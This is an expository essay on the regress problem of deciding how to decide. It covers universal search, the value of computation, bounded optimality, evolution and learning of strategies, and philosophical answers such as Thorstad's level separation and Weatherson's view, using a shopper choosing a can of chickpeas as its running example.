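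The same thing can happen in a single person's reasoning. Suppose a project would bring benefits of 10 and cost 9. A planner who overestimates both by 30 per cent compares 13 with 11.7 and rightly goes ahead. If she learns to estimate the benefits correctly but still overestimates the cost, she compares 10 with 11.7 and turns the project down. Limits on time have a similar effect. A chess player with two minutes left and thirty legal moves can follow the ideal of considering every move, at four seconds each, but she may well do better to spend forty seconds on each of the three that look promising.

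The theory allows that approximating an ideal can sometimes help. In 2018 the computer scientist Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel argued that people with incoherent probabilities can benefit from becoming less incoherent, provided they do so in the right way. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance, for example, moving straight towards the nearest coherent set of probabilities makes their probabilities more accurate whatever the truth is. But they have to find that set first. If someone gives each possible value of an unknown digit of pi a probability of one tenth, the nearest coherent set gives the true value a probability of 1, so they have to work out the digit to know which way to move.

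The agent could instead ask what a perfect reasoner would advise someone with the agent's limits to do. The adviser would tell the professor to decline and the chess player to look at three moves. This removes the problem of the second best, because the advice allows for every limit at once. But the agent still has to work out which procedure is best for it, given the time and effort thinking takes, and that is the question that started the regress. In the bet on which programs halt, no program is best, so even a perfect adviser could not name one.

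### Running every program at once

An agent that has ten methods and no idea which is best could give each a tenth of its time. If the best method takes an hour on its own, the agent will have its answer within ten hours, without having chosen among the methods. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin extended this idea to all possible programs with his universal search.

1. Write every program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
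2. Give each program a share of the running time that halves with each bit of length. A program of l bits gets a share of 1/2^l. The code ensures that the shares add up to no more than the whole.
3. Whenever a program outputs a proposed solution, check it.
4. Stop at the first solution that passes, and otherwise keep running all the programs.

If a program of l bits can find a solution in time t, including the time to check it, the search takes at most about 2^l × t. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the running time, so if it needs one second when run alone, the search may take about a million seconds, or 12 days.

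| Length of the program | Share of the time | Longest wait if the program needs one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 1/1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | About 1/1,000,000 | 12 days |
| 30 bits | About 1/1,000,000,000 | 34 years |
| 40 bits | About 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 35,000 years |

The multiplier depends on the program's length but not on the size of the problem. If the same 20-bit program solves larger cases, the search still takes at most about a million times as long as the program. Theorists therefore call the search optimal up to a constant factor. That factor matters a great deal to a person waiting for the answer, since it reaches about a trillion for a 40-bit program, which is only as long as five characters of ordinary text.

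The search also needs a way to recognise a correct solution. If the 500-digit number in Lipman's gamble is not prime, the search can look for two factors and check them by multiplying. If the number is prime, a search for factors will never end. In the bet on a digit of pi, some very short program prints "7", but the search has no way to check that answer without another way of finding the digit.

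Many practical choices are like the digit. It is easy to check that a knapsack is within the weight limit and holds goods worth at least 100, but much harder to check that no other load is better. Universal search therefore suits someone who wants a load that meets a standard. It is a way of satisficing, but it doesn't choose the standard.

In 2002 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a refinement that replaces the check on each answer with a proof about the program. It starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, such as one that computes the digits of pi. It spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that other programs always give the same output as the first within stated time limits. It spends another tenth computing those limits for the current input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

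For any program that has such a proof, Hutter's method takes at most about five times the program's proven time limit, plus some time to work out the limits and a fixed time to find the proof. This avoids the multiplier of a million, but the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit of length, so the fixed time may be far longer than anyone could wait. The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer, such as a program for pi, and nobody has a program that defines which job a person should take.

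Both methods avoid the choice among programs, but each is itself a procedure that the agent could have rejected for another, so by premise 4 the agent would have to choose it rationally. Someone also has to choose the language the programs are written in. A program that takes 20 bits in one language may take 30 in another, which lengthens the wait from 12 days to 34 years. The usual defence is that changing the language changes the running time by at most a constant factor, but constant factors account for most of the time and computation that thinking takes.

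Savage's agent has to deduct that cost from its winnings. Suppose a 20-bit program could solve a problem worth $10 using $4 of computing time, and the agent could check the solution. If the agent knew which program to run, it would gain $6. Universal search might cost over $4 million to find the same solution, so the agent needs a rule for when to give up, which universal search doesn't provide.

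## Can a designer, evolution or learning choose the procedure?

Something other than the agent could supply that rule before the agent starts. An engineer can build a stopping rule into a machine, natural selection can leave an animal with one, and practice can give one to a person who never thinks about it. The agent then uses a procedure it did not choose, which contradicts premise 4. But an engineer also has to choose procedures, and evolution and practice may not produce good ones.

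### The value of one more computation

An engineer who wants a machine to stop thinking at the right time needs a measure of what more thinking is worth. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed the value of computation. This is the expected improvement in the machine's choice if it performs a computation and then goes on thinking in the best way, minus whatever it loses by doing all that thinking. The machine should perform the computation with the highest value, and act when none has a positive value.

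To work this out exactly, the agent would have to consider everything it might later compute. Russell and Wefald therefore made a single-step assumption, which values each computation as though the agent would act straight after it. For a computation c,

V(c) = E[ max EU after c ] − max EU now − cost(c),

where E averages over the possible outputs of c. This is Good's test applied to one step of thinking.

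*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses a problem that shows how the assumption can fail. An agent predicts whether a share price will rise or fall, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Each round of thought produces a hint, "up" or "down", and the probability that a hint is "up" is the same as the unknown probability that the price will rise. At first, the agent treats every value of that probability as equally likely.

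With no hints, a prediction is worth 0. After one hint the agent is right two times in three, so its prediction is worth 0.33. Suppose the first hint was "up" and each further hint reduces the payoff by 0.02. A second hint can only confirm the first or cancel it. Either way, "up" is still at least as good a prediction as "down", so one more hint is worth nothing by itself and the agent stops under the single-step rule. It would do better to get a second hint, and a third if the second is "down".

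| Plan after one "up" hint | Expected payoff | Average further cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Get one more hint | 0.333 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Get one more, and a third to break a tie | 0.400 | 0.027 | 0.373 |

The single-step rule is optimal if each computation improves the choice by less than the one before. This condition fails here because the second hint adds nothing by itself but makes the third one useful.

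A flawed rule can still be worth using. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald concede that their assumption is untenable in general. Yet the program they built on it for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

Spending some effort on deciding how to think can also improve the result when total effort is fixed. Eric Horvitz concluded this in his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, and *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses how to divide the total. For example, suppose someone has ten minutes, and each minute of work produces 1 unit, plus half a unit for every minute spent planning. Four minutes of planning leave six minutes of work at 3 units each, which makes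 18 units, compared with 10 without planning. This is the best division, but finding it also takes time unless someone has already worked it out.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose judging a whole program over all the situations it will meet, because designers control the program. They argue that a designer should not try to make every deliberation optimal. To find the best way to think about each chess move, a machine would need a further computation, which is often harder than choosing the move.

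Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that it will face environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when program l runs on M in E. A bounded-optimal program is one that achieves

max Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L.

V needs no separate penalty for time spent thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that thinks for too long loses on the clock, which lowers its V.

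Some program always meets this definition if the machine's memory is finite. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. The computer can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results, though they do not identify it.

A designer can identify the best program for much simpler machines. In one example, a machine has three rules for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The machine runs rules in a fixed order until a deadline, then acts on the best answer so far. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, it should run only the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second rule often fails to finish.

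| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 0.21 |

No other order beats 0.25, so two of these programs tie for best.

Russell and Subramanian apply the same method to a simulated machine that reads postcodes on letters and must finish each letter before the next arrives. They give it 40 neural networks, and the slower networks are more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks does about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. There are over a trillion ways to pick a set from 40 networks, but their method needs only about a million steps because it builds long sequences out of the best short ones.

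The mail sorter faces no regress because it runs its sequence on every letter and never compares that sequence with another. Russell and Subramanian compared the sequences beforehand. Even the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the machine need not represent it.

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

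V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. The program can match any rival if it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

In this version, the designer doesn't need to know the deadline. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, then 4, doubling the deadline each time, and runs them in turn. With the three rules above and a machine four times as fast, the combined program has the 2-second rule's answer after half a second and the 7-second rule's answer after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best program for the random deadline takes 7 seconds to reach an answer worth 0.5. A factor of four is much easier to accept than the factor of a million in universal search, but the designer must already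 know the best program for each deadline.

### Does the designer face the regress instead?

A designer has to choose a method of design, and design takes work. Russell and Subramanian chose to consider only fixed sequences of ready-made rules. Some other kind of program might have sorted the mail better, and they could have spent more time looking for one. They think strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the range of programs is larger. Trying every program is infeasible even at 100 bits, let alone 67 million.

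Unlike the agent, the designer usually has no letter about to arrive, and can use one design for many decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design uses resources worth as much as 1,000 correctly sorted letters and improves the average result by 0.05 per letter. The improvement makes up for those resources after 20,000 letters, or just over two days at six a minute. Design effort that would be absurd for a single decision is trivial when spread over a year. The designer can therefore be careless about the higher levels, but that still means stopping somewhere without having shown that it is the best place to stop.

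The designer's estimate of the environment matters too. A sequence that is optimal when letters arrive every ten seconds on average may be poor if they start arriving every three seconds.

One could also treat bounded optimality purely as a standard, which, like expected utility used the same way, starts no regress. A program meets the standard if it does better than the others on its machine, whether someone designed it carefully or typed it by accident. But this doesn't help an agent or a designer know whether their program meets the standard.

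### Survival as a chooser

Natural selection does not deliberate, so it has no procedure to justify. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. No turtle compared this rule with others; the rule spread because turtles that used worse ones left fewer descendants.

The economist Armen Alchian applied the same idea to firms in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Similarly, a market can leave only firms with workable methods, even if nobody in those firms knows why the methods work. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as though they maximised profits, since a firm that behaved very differently would be unlikely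 to stay in business.

Selection among firms would explain how good procedures become common without anyone choosing them, but it guarantees less than Friedman's argument needs. Alchian stressed that a firm needs to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, so a mediocre method can survive if competitors use worse ones. Firms can also survive by luck. If 1,024 firms each have an even chance of failing every year, about one will last ten years, whatever its method.

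Sidney Winter, who later stated the regress, examined the selection argument in 1964. Selection acts on firms' lasting rules of behaviour, not on single decisions, and it can only favour rules that some firm already uses. Good rules spread only if profitable firms expand and keep the same rules as they grow, rather than paying out their profits or changing their methods every year.

Selection may not favour the rule with the highest expected profit. Suppose a bold rule doubles a firm's capital in a good year and cuts it to 40 per cent in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. On average it multiplies capital by 1.2 a year, which is more than a cautious rule that multiplies it by 1.05 every year. But after one good year and one bad year, the bold firm has 80 per cent of its original capital and the cautious firm has about 110 per cent. If all firms have their good and bad years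 together, firms using the cautious rule will eventually hold nearly all the capital.

When the environment changes, selection lags behind. Turtle hatchlings near a lit road crawl inland, for example, because their rule for finding the sea evolved on beaches without street lamps. The lag can be long. Suppose firms with rule A grow by 10 per cent a year and firms with rule B by 5 per cent. If they start level, A's firms hold 91 per cent of the capital after 50 years. Then conditions change, and A's firms shrink by 20 per cent a year while B's grow as before. B's firms take almost nine years to catch up, and until then most of the capital is in firms with the worse rule. If B had died out before the change, selection alone could not have brought it back.

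### Learning which strategy to use

Learning can respond within a lifetime. In *SSL* (2006), the psychologists Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people choose among strategies in proportion to how well each has paid so far. If q(i) is a person's current expectation for strategy i, then

probability of using i = q(i) / Σ q(j),

and whatever the strategy earns is added to its q. With expectations of 20 and 10, the person uses the better strategy two times in three. If it then earns 1, the odds become 21 to 10.

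Rieskamp and Otto tested this in four studies. In one, participants decided 168 times which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six pieces of information about each, and learned from feedback. One strategy, take-the-best, is to use only the most reliable piece of information that differs between the companies. Another is to weight all six pieces and add them up. The experimenters arranged the companies so that take-the-best did better for some participants and adding up did better for others. In all four studies, once people had enough practice, the strategy that performed best also best predicted their answers.

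Keeping a single running score for each strategy is limiting when problems vary. Suppose take-the-best is right 90 per cent of the time on half the problems and 60 per cent on the other half, and adding up has the opposite record. Either strategy alone is right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who can tell the two kinds of problem apart is right 90 per cent of the time by using the better strategy for each. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposes that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from features of the problem, then use the strategy with the best predicted balance of the two.

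In one of their experiments, people practised two ways of sorting a list and then chose between them for new lists. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Merge sort orders small groups and then combines them. For a list of 16 items, cocktail sort takes 15 comparisons if the list is already in order and 120 if it is reversed, while merge sort takes 32 in both cases. People's choices varied with the length and disorder of the list, as the model predicted. A learner with only one score per strategy would not vary its choice with the list.

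The participants in these experiments solve the level 1 problem through experience rather than by calculation. Learning still requires feedback and enough similar problems, which is much the same condition that Conlisk set. Someone making a single bet on a digit of pi has neither, though years of doing sums may have taught them roughly how long a calculation takes. The participants also didn't choose how to learn, so if their way of learning is a good one, evolution or earlier learning must explain why.

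### Learning when to stop thinking

Callaway and his co-authors use learning to estimate the value of computation. They note that the benefit of thinking further usually lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything relevant, both of which are fairly easy to work out. After one "up" hint about the share price, one more hint adds 0 and full knowledge of the probability would add 0.17. They estimate the true value as a weighted average of such amounts, minus a multiple of the cost, and have a program learn the weights by practice.

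On the share problem, with up to 29 hints allowed, the learned rule was never more than 5.2 per cent worse than the optimal one. It beat the single-step rule by 20 per cent on average where the optimal rule used more than one hint. The researchers also tested the method on a manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only some of the simulations she would like to run. The method was worth using there even after they counted the computation it needed.

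But practice took computation too. For the share problem, the program tried 500 settings of the weights on 2,500 practice problems each, or 1.25 million problems in all. That is reasonable for a machine that will make many millions of predictions, but far too much for one that will make ten. The researchers also decided which amounts to average and how long to train. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), which extends exact methods to larger problems, most recent studies still use single-step or other approximate solutions, or keep to small problems, because of the computation involved.

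Some psychologists use the same mathematics to explain people's behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher describes the problem the mind has to solve, lists the methods the brain could use and the time and effort each takes, works out the best one, and compares it with what people do. For example, people who start an estimate from an irrelevant number tend to end up too close to it. On a resource-rational account, they adjust the number step by step and stop when another step would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth. The researcher does the optimising, and the account doesn't explain how people came to have the method. If the predictions fail, the researcher may also revise the assumptions about time and effort, so a good fit is stronger evidence when someone has measured these independently.

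### An optimum that nobody computes

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object that metareasoning only repeats the original problem. Instead of maximising its utility U, a metareasoning agent maximises U − C, where C is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate an option. Maximising U − C is, like Conlisk's F(P), a new problem that itself takes resources to solve, and it is typically harder than the original. They conclude that no agent can take full account of the resources its own thinking uses.

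Their alternative separates the agent from an observer. The agent simply tries to maximise U until its resources unexpectedly run out, and then acts on what it has. To someone watching, it looks as though the agent had deliberately traded utility against the cost of thinking. Ortega and his co-authors measure that cost by how far thinking moves the agent from its initial tendencies. Let Q(x) be the probability that it would choose x without thinking, and P(x) the probability after thinking. The observer sees an agent that maximises

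F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the information cost. The number α sets how much utility a unit of information is worth, so a high α describes an agent with ample resources. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x) e^{αU(x)} / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is 0 the agent follows its initial tendencies, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option.

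The agent can behave this way without calculating F. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^{α(U(x) − U*)}, where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Suppose one option in ten is good, with utility 1, and the rest have utility 0.

| α | Chance of ending with a good option | Options examined on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
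| 1 | 23% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 69% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 94% | 9.4 |

These figures are the same for a thousand options or a million, so the method is attractive for very large searches. With α at 3, the agent's F is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36. Always ending with a good option would give 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, and not thinking would give 0.10.

The result depends on measuring cost by information. If the agent is instead charged for each option it examines, as in Savage's kind of problem, and the charge is 0.05, the agent with α = 3 nets about 0.69 − 0.35 = 0.34, while one that draws until it finds a good option nets 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to computing time or memory.

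The agent only draws and accepts options, without solving the optimisation problem, and the theorist derives the formula that describes the result. But something has to set α and U* in the acceptance rule. Ortega and his co-authors write that the agent can control the difficulty of its search by choosing a suitable α, which is a choice at level 1. If α instead just records the resources the agent had, the agent makes no such choice, but calling its behaviour "optimal" then means less. They point out that, for any behaviour, one can construct a function that it maximises.

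The method also assumes that the agent can evaluate each option it draws in a fixed number of steps. Someone looking for the longest straw in a large pile can do this by measuring each straw as it comes. Neither this method nor universal search suits the bet on a remote digit of pi, because checking an answer requires computing the digit.

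## Can it be rational to stop without deciding to stop?

A turtle finds the sea by following a rule and a shopper makes choices out of habit, but neither chose to have the rule or the habit. Premise 4 of the regress argument requires the agent to choose every procedure rationally, so it implies that none of the resulting choices is rational. Several philosophers think this premise is mistaken.

An everyday case helps in comparing their views. Brian Weatherson's *Ties* (2024) describes a shopper, David, who needs a can of chickpeas and takes the nearest one that isn't leaking or badly dented. The remaining details here are invented. Suppose two cans are equally easy to reach, but the left-hand one has a slightly faded label, which suggests that it is older. The chance that it has gone bad is two in a million, compared with one in a million for the right-hand can, and eating bad chickpeas would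 be as unpleasant for David as losing $500. The right-hand can is therefore better by a twentieth of a cent. Working this out from what he can see would take David ten seconds, which are worth five cents to him. He takes the faded can without thinking about it.

Few people would say that David did anything wrong, even though he did not take the can with the highest expected utility or choose his way of choosing. Philosophy Talk's *How Do Decisions Ever Get Made?* discusses a similar puzzle about breakfast cereal. Explaining a shopper's quick choice by an earlier decision to pick the tastiest cereal leaves that earlier decision to explain. Denying that the shopper makes a decision doesn't help either, since quick everyday choices surely count as decisions.

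### Judging a choice and making one

In golf, the player who takes the fewest strokes wins. That is a standard for judging rounds, while "keep your head still" is part of a procedure for playing one. A player can meet the standard without thinking about it, and thinking about it may make them play worse.

Expected utility theory may also be only a standard for judging choices. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains that the theory specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, but not the mental process that leads to them. Someone walking to a shop for soap could at any moment turn back, start running or hum the national anthem. The theory requires the walker only to do what is best, not to evaluate all these options at every step, as some writers think. Sticking to a plan or a habit is often a reliable way to do what is best with little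 effort.

If this is right, premise 4 is false. David could have taken the better can out of habit, on a friend's advice or by luck, and it would still have been the better can. Someone judging David can also ask whether he used the best procedure, and whether he had a good way of choosing procedures, but David doesn't have to answer these questions before he picks up a can.

By the same standard, calculating looks like a mistake. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* (2017), considers an agent who can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then go that way. Let q be the agent's probability that the calculation will favour left, and let c be the cost of calculating. Then

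EU(calculate) = q · EU(left) + (1 − q) · EU(right) − c.

The first two terms are an average of the two options, so they can't add up to more than the better one. Once the agent deducts c, calculating is worse than taking the better option directly. Calculating costs David at least five cents, while taking the wrong can costs him only a twentieth of a cent. Schwarz assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts the agent is unsure about, such as whether a can has gone bad. This is usually true, because the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

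A logically omniscient agent never has a reason to calculate, so an agent that does have one must be less than perfect. Schwarz thinks it is then unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right standard, and does not conclude that people should never calculate. Treating expected utility as a standard removes the demand for endless choices, but it doesn't settle which standard suits a person who has to think.

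### What use is a standard that nobody can apply?

In the textbook chapter's example, someone has ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 and will win £100 for the right answer. The best act is to say "181 and 457". Almost nobody can find those numbers in time, so telling people to take the best act is little help.

Moral philosophers make the same complaint about act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The usual reply, as Frazier (1994) describes it in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures*, is that the theory explains what makes acts right, and its uselessness as a procedure is irrelevant. He finds this reply effective but somewhat unappealing.

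Whether the reply is enough depends on what we want from a theory. Holly Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, discusses a mayor whose moral code requires her to cut the city's budget in the least damaging way, but who doesn't know whether that means cutting education or public transport. Many philosophers handle such cases by distinguishing what would in fact be best from what someone ought to do given what they believe.

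The second kind of "ought" is meant to be usable, but it is unclear how usable it must be. *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012) describes an "instruction manual" approach, in which the goal is a procedure almost anyone can follow, however confused they are. It quotes Smith's phrase for this goal, a duty to which the agent has "infallible access". David's rule about leaks and dents comes close. But a rule that is easy to follow can still be bad, and if David starts to wonder whether his rule is bad, he will need guidance about rules as well.

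The philosopher Andrew Sepielli describes this regress in *Should you look before you leap*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He wants morality to guide his actions, but he can be unsure about moral rules, about rules for dealing with that uncertainty, and so on. This uncertainty rarely stops him from acting. He is unsure of nearly everything in the sense that he wouldn't bet his life on it, but he is rarely conscious of being unsure. He can play an A7 chord on a guitar without thinking, though he has to think about it on a banjo. People need rules only for the doubts they are conscious of, and those soon run out. David has no conscious doubts about how to pick a can, so he needs no rule for it.

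Sepielli thinks this explains how people manage to act, but not why it is all right to do so. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a child should take a certain medicine. If she drinks a large coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription, she is as reckless as if she had written it while still in doubt. Losing a doubt is not enough to make it rational to stop thinking. Sepielli says considering more levels is still worthwhile, because it puts off the unguided choice and makes it better informed. He cites Good's theorem in assuming more thought nearly always has some value. But that theorem is about free information, so it gives David no reason to spend five cents' worth of time on a can.

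### Does the reason for stopping have to be in the agent's mind?

In the subtitle of the 1991 essay *Deciding How to Decide*, Smith asked whether there is a regress problem at all. Thorstad refers readers to that essay and to Hanti Lin's 2014 paper, *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, for discussion of what the problem might be. Lin starts from the fact that people in daily life may ask whether they have considered enough alternatives, or which decision rule to use, but soon stop asking such questions. For Lin, the problem is to explain what would make it rational to stop there. This is a better question than how anyone could finish an endless series, because it allows for good and bad places to stop.

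Lin's discussion uses the distinction between internalism and externalism, which is more familiar from the theory of justified belief. Internalists about belief hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, such as a reason they could give. Externalists hold that other facts can also justify it. Suppose someone reads the time from a reliable clock whose accuracy they have never checked. An externalist can say that the clock's reliability helps to justify their belief, even if they have no evidence that the clock is reliable.

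The same disagreement arises over choices. An internalist would look for something in David's mind that makes it reasonable to stop, such as the impression that the cans are alike. For an externalist, it may be enough that taking the nearest undamaged can works well in shops like this one. Now suppose one in five of the shop's cans has gone bad with no outward sign, and David doesn't know this. He has the same thoughts and takes a can in the same way. An internalist would say his choice is just as rational as before, while an externalist could say his habit is no longer a rational way to choose.

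Justified belief has its own regress, since a belief that supports another seems to need support itself. Lin lists three responses. Foundationalists hold that the chain ends in beliefs whose justification does not require further beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent set, and reject the idea of a chain. Infinitists accept that the chain is endless, but say that the justifications can exist even if nobody has gone through them all.

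Each response suggests a way to answer Savage's regress. A foundationalist could say that David may rely on a habit he never chose. A coherentist could say that his habit is rational because it fits with his other beliefs, including what he thinks his time is worth. An infinitist could say that at every level there is a good reason not to think further, and that David need not consider these reasons before he acts. The infinitist thus rejects the word "first" in premise 4.

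Lin says his solution suggests a new way of looking at both standard Bayesian theory and the theory of adaptive rationality. The two theories seem to fall on opposite sides of the distinction. On one common version of Bayesian theory, rationality only requires having coherent preferences, which is a fact about the agent. Adaptive rationality depends on how well simple rules suit the environment where people use them. David's habit could be rational on either theory but not on the other.

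Bradley (2025) argues that internalist norms can always guide people in a way that externalist norms cannot. But Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the regress forces us to accept at least one externalist norm. Like Sepielli, he is concerned with people who are unsure about basic principles and about how to act under that uncertainty. He proposes a norm that requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do, and that applies whatever they believe about the norm itself. Their beliefs still guide them, but they don't have to choose the norm that makes those beliefs matter.

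### Thorstad's level separation

Thorstad presents the levels as a series of ever larger decision problems, starting with how much to save for retirement this year. Each problem adds the options from the next level up, so it describes the person's choices more fully than the last. But it also takes more thought to solve and looks less like a problem anyone really faces. Thorstad wants a solution to show which problem a limited agent faces, whether that problem usually has a rational answer, and how the agent could face it.

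Thorstad rejects two existing strategies. The first, which he calls the way of indirection, counts an act as rational if it results from rational deliberation. Simon took this view in 1976. Thorstad tests it with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. They often sense that they may be wrong, but checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so their policy on when to check may be rational. Thorstad wants to say that the policy is rational but that the answer and the reasoning that led to it are not. The way of indirection rules this out because it would count the answer as rational too.

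Thorstad's second target, the way of weakening, requires only a good enough choice. He imagines a shopper who could spend half an hour finding the best of many artisanal vinegars, although almost any would do. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by deciding at some level to stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad agrees that people should make some decisions without thinking about how to make them, but he says a solution to the regress has to justify doing so. Acting without deliberating does not guarantee a satisfactory result, and a satisficer may have to think about what standard to set. Thorstad also points out that people who discover they have booked the wrong hotel room usually want to change it, which would be strange if they thought the booking was rational.

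Thorstad's own strategy, level separation, is to judge an act by comparing its expected utility with that of other acts, and a procedure by comparing its expected utility with that of other procedures. The cost of thinking counts against the procedure but not against the act. At each level, only the best option is fully rational. Thorstad adds that procedures deserve at least as much attention as acts. He would therefore judge David differently than defenders of the other two strategies would.

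| View | Taking the faded can | Taking a can without comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| Indirection | Rational, because the procedure was | Rational |
| Weakening | Rational, because the can is good enough | Rational, because the procedure is good enough |
| Level separation | Not fully rational, by a twentieth of a cent | Rational, if no other procedure is better |

On this view, premise 4 is false because the rationality of an act doesn't depend on how the agent chose the procedure. A single solution also doesn't have to satisfy every level at once. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at higher ones. If someone did face a choice among ways of deliberating at the twelfth level, the rational choice might be to do nothing there. People also handle the second level largely through feelings, such as a sense of difficulty, so they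 don't need to represent the problem to themselves.

This answers the claim that nobody can choose rationally, but the standard is very strict. Procedures, like cans, can be nearly identical. If "take the nearest can, unless the label is faded" needs no more effort than David's rule and does very slightly better, then his procedure was not fully rational either. Thorstad can soften this by allowing degrees of rationality, so that David's choice of can and his procedure are both highly rational without being the best. Thorstad's view also implies that no choice is fully rational in the bet on which programs halt, where there is no best program. He accepts that such dilemmas can arise but does not regard them as part of the regress.

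### Weatherson's separation of rational action from expected utility

Unlike Thorstad, Weatherson thinks David may rationally take any undamaged can within easy reach, and can easily know this. Expected utility theory permits more than one choice only if their expected utilities are exactly equal. Mass-produced goods are almost never exact duplicates, since one can has a tiny dent and another a torn label, and even a one-in-a-million difference in risk breaks the tie. Weatherson concludes that the rational act is not always the one with the highest expected utility.

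Thorstad could reply that when we say David did nothing wrong, we are really judging his procedure. The can he took is slightly worse, after all, and David would presumably swap it if he learned this and swapping took no effort. Weatherson could answer that this would be a different choice, since David would no longer have to work out which can was better. They disagree partly about whether the effort of finding the best act can make a slightly worse one rational or only excuse the agent for taking it.

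Weatherson also thinks trying to maximise can leave people worse off, though he is cautious about the evidence. In a 2002 study, Barry Schwartz and colleagues found that people who look for the best product are less happy with their choices than people who settle. A 2006 study of job seekers found that maximisers got higher salaries but were less satisfied with their jobs. Another way of dividing people into the two groups showed no such difference.

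Weatherson still holds that a rational person follows the best solution to Conlisk's F(P), the problem that includes the cost of thinking. But the person does not have to work out what that solution is, and their reason for following it does not have to be that it is best. The economist Miles Kimball suggested that someone might spend an afternoon deciding how carefully to compare products on all their future shopping trips. Weatherson thinks David should shop the way he would have decided to, without spending the afternoon on it.

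David uses a simplified picture of the shop in which all undamaged cans are safe. He still checks the date on the milk, because bottles side by side can expire ten days apart, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. He treats the cans differently because he can easily find an expired bottle or a cracked egg but can do little to detect a bad can. The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the difference, since all three items cost the same.

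Weatherson gives two main reasons for allowing people to follow rules they have not chosen. One is that designers of machines with limited powers give the machines good rules without requiring them to reflect on those rules, much as in work on bounded optimality. The other comes from debates about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. If people could follow a rule only by following another rule for applying it, they could never follow any, so they must follow some rules without a further rule for applying them.

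Weatherson must also explain why the regress should stop at F(P). He borrows an idea from Conlisk, who imagined Martian economists whose models assume full information but limited computation. In these models, a driver knows the distance between every pair of stops but may be unable to work out the shortest route. If human economists urged the Martians to allow for missing information, the Martians could object that an agent may also lack information about its own situation, and about the problem of choosing under that ignorance, and so on without end. The human economists would reply that the agent should do what is best given the information it has, even if it is unsure exactly what information that is. Weatherson thinks they should likewise say that an agent should do what is best given its limited computational powers, even if it can't work out what that is.

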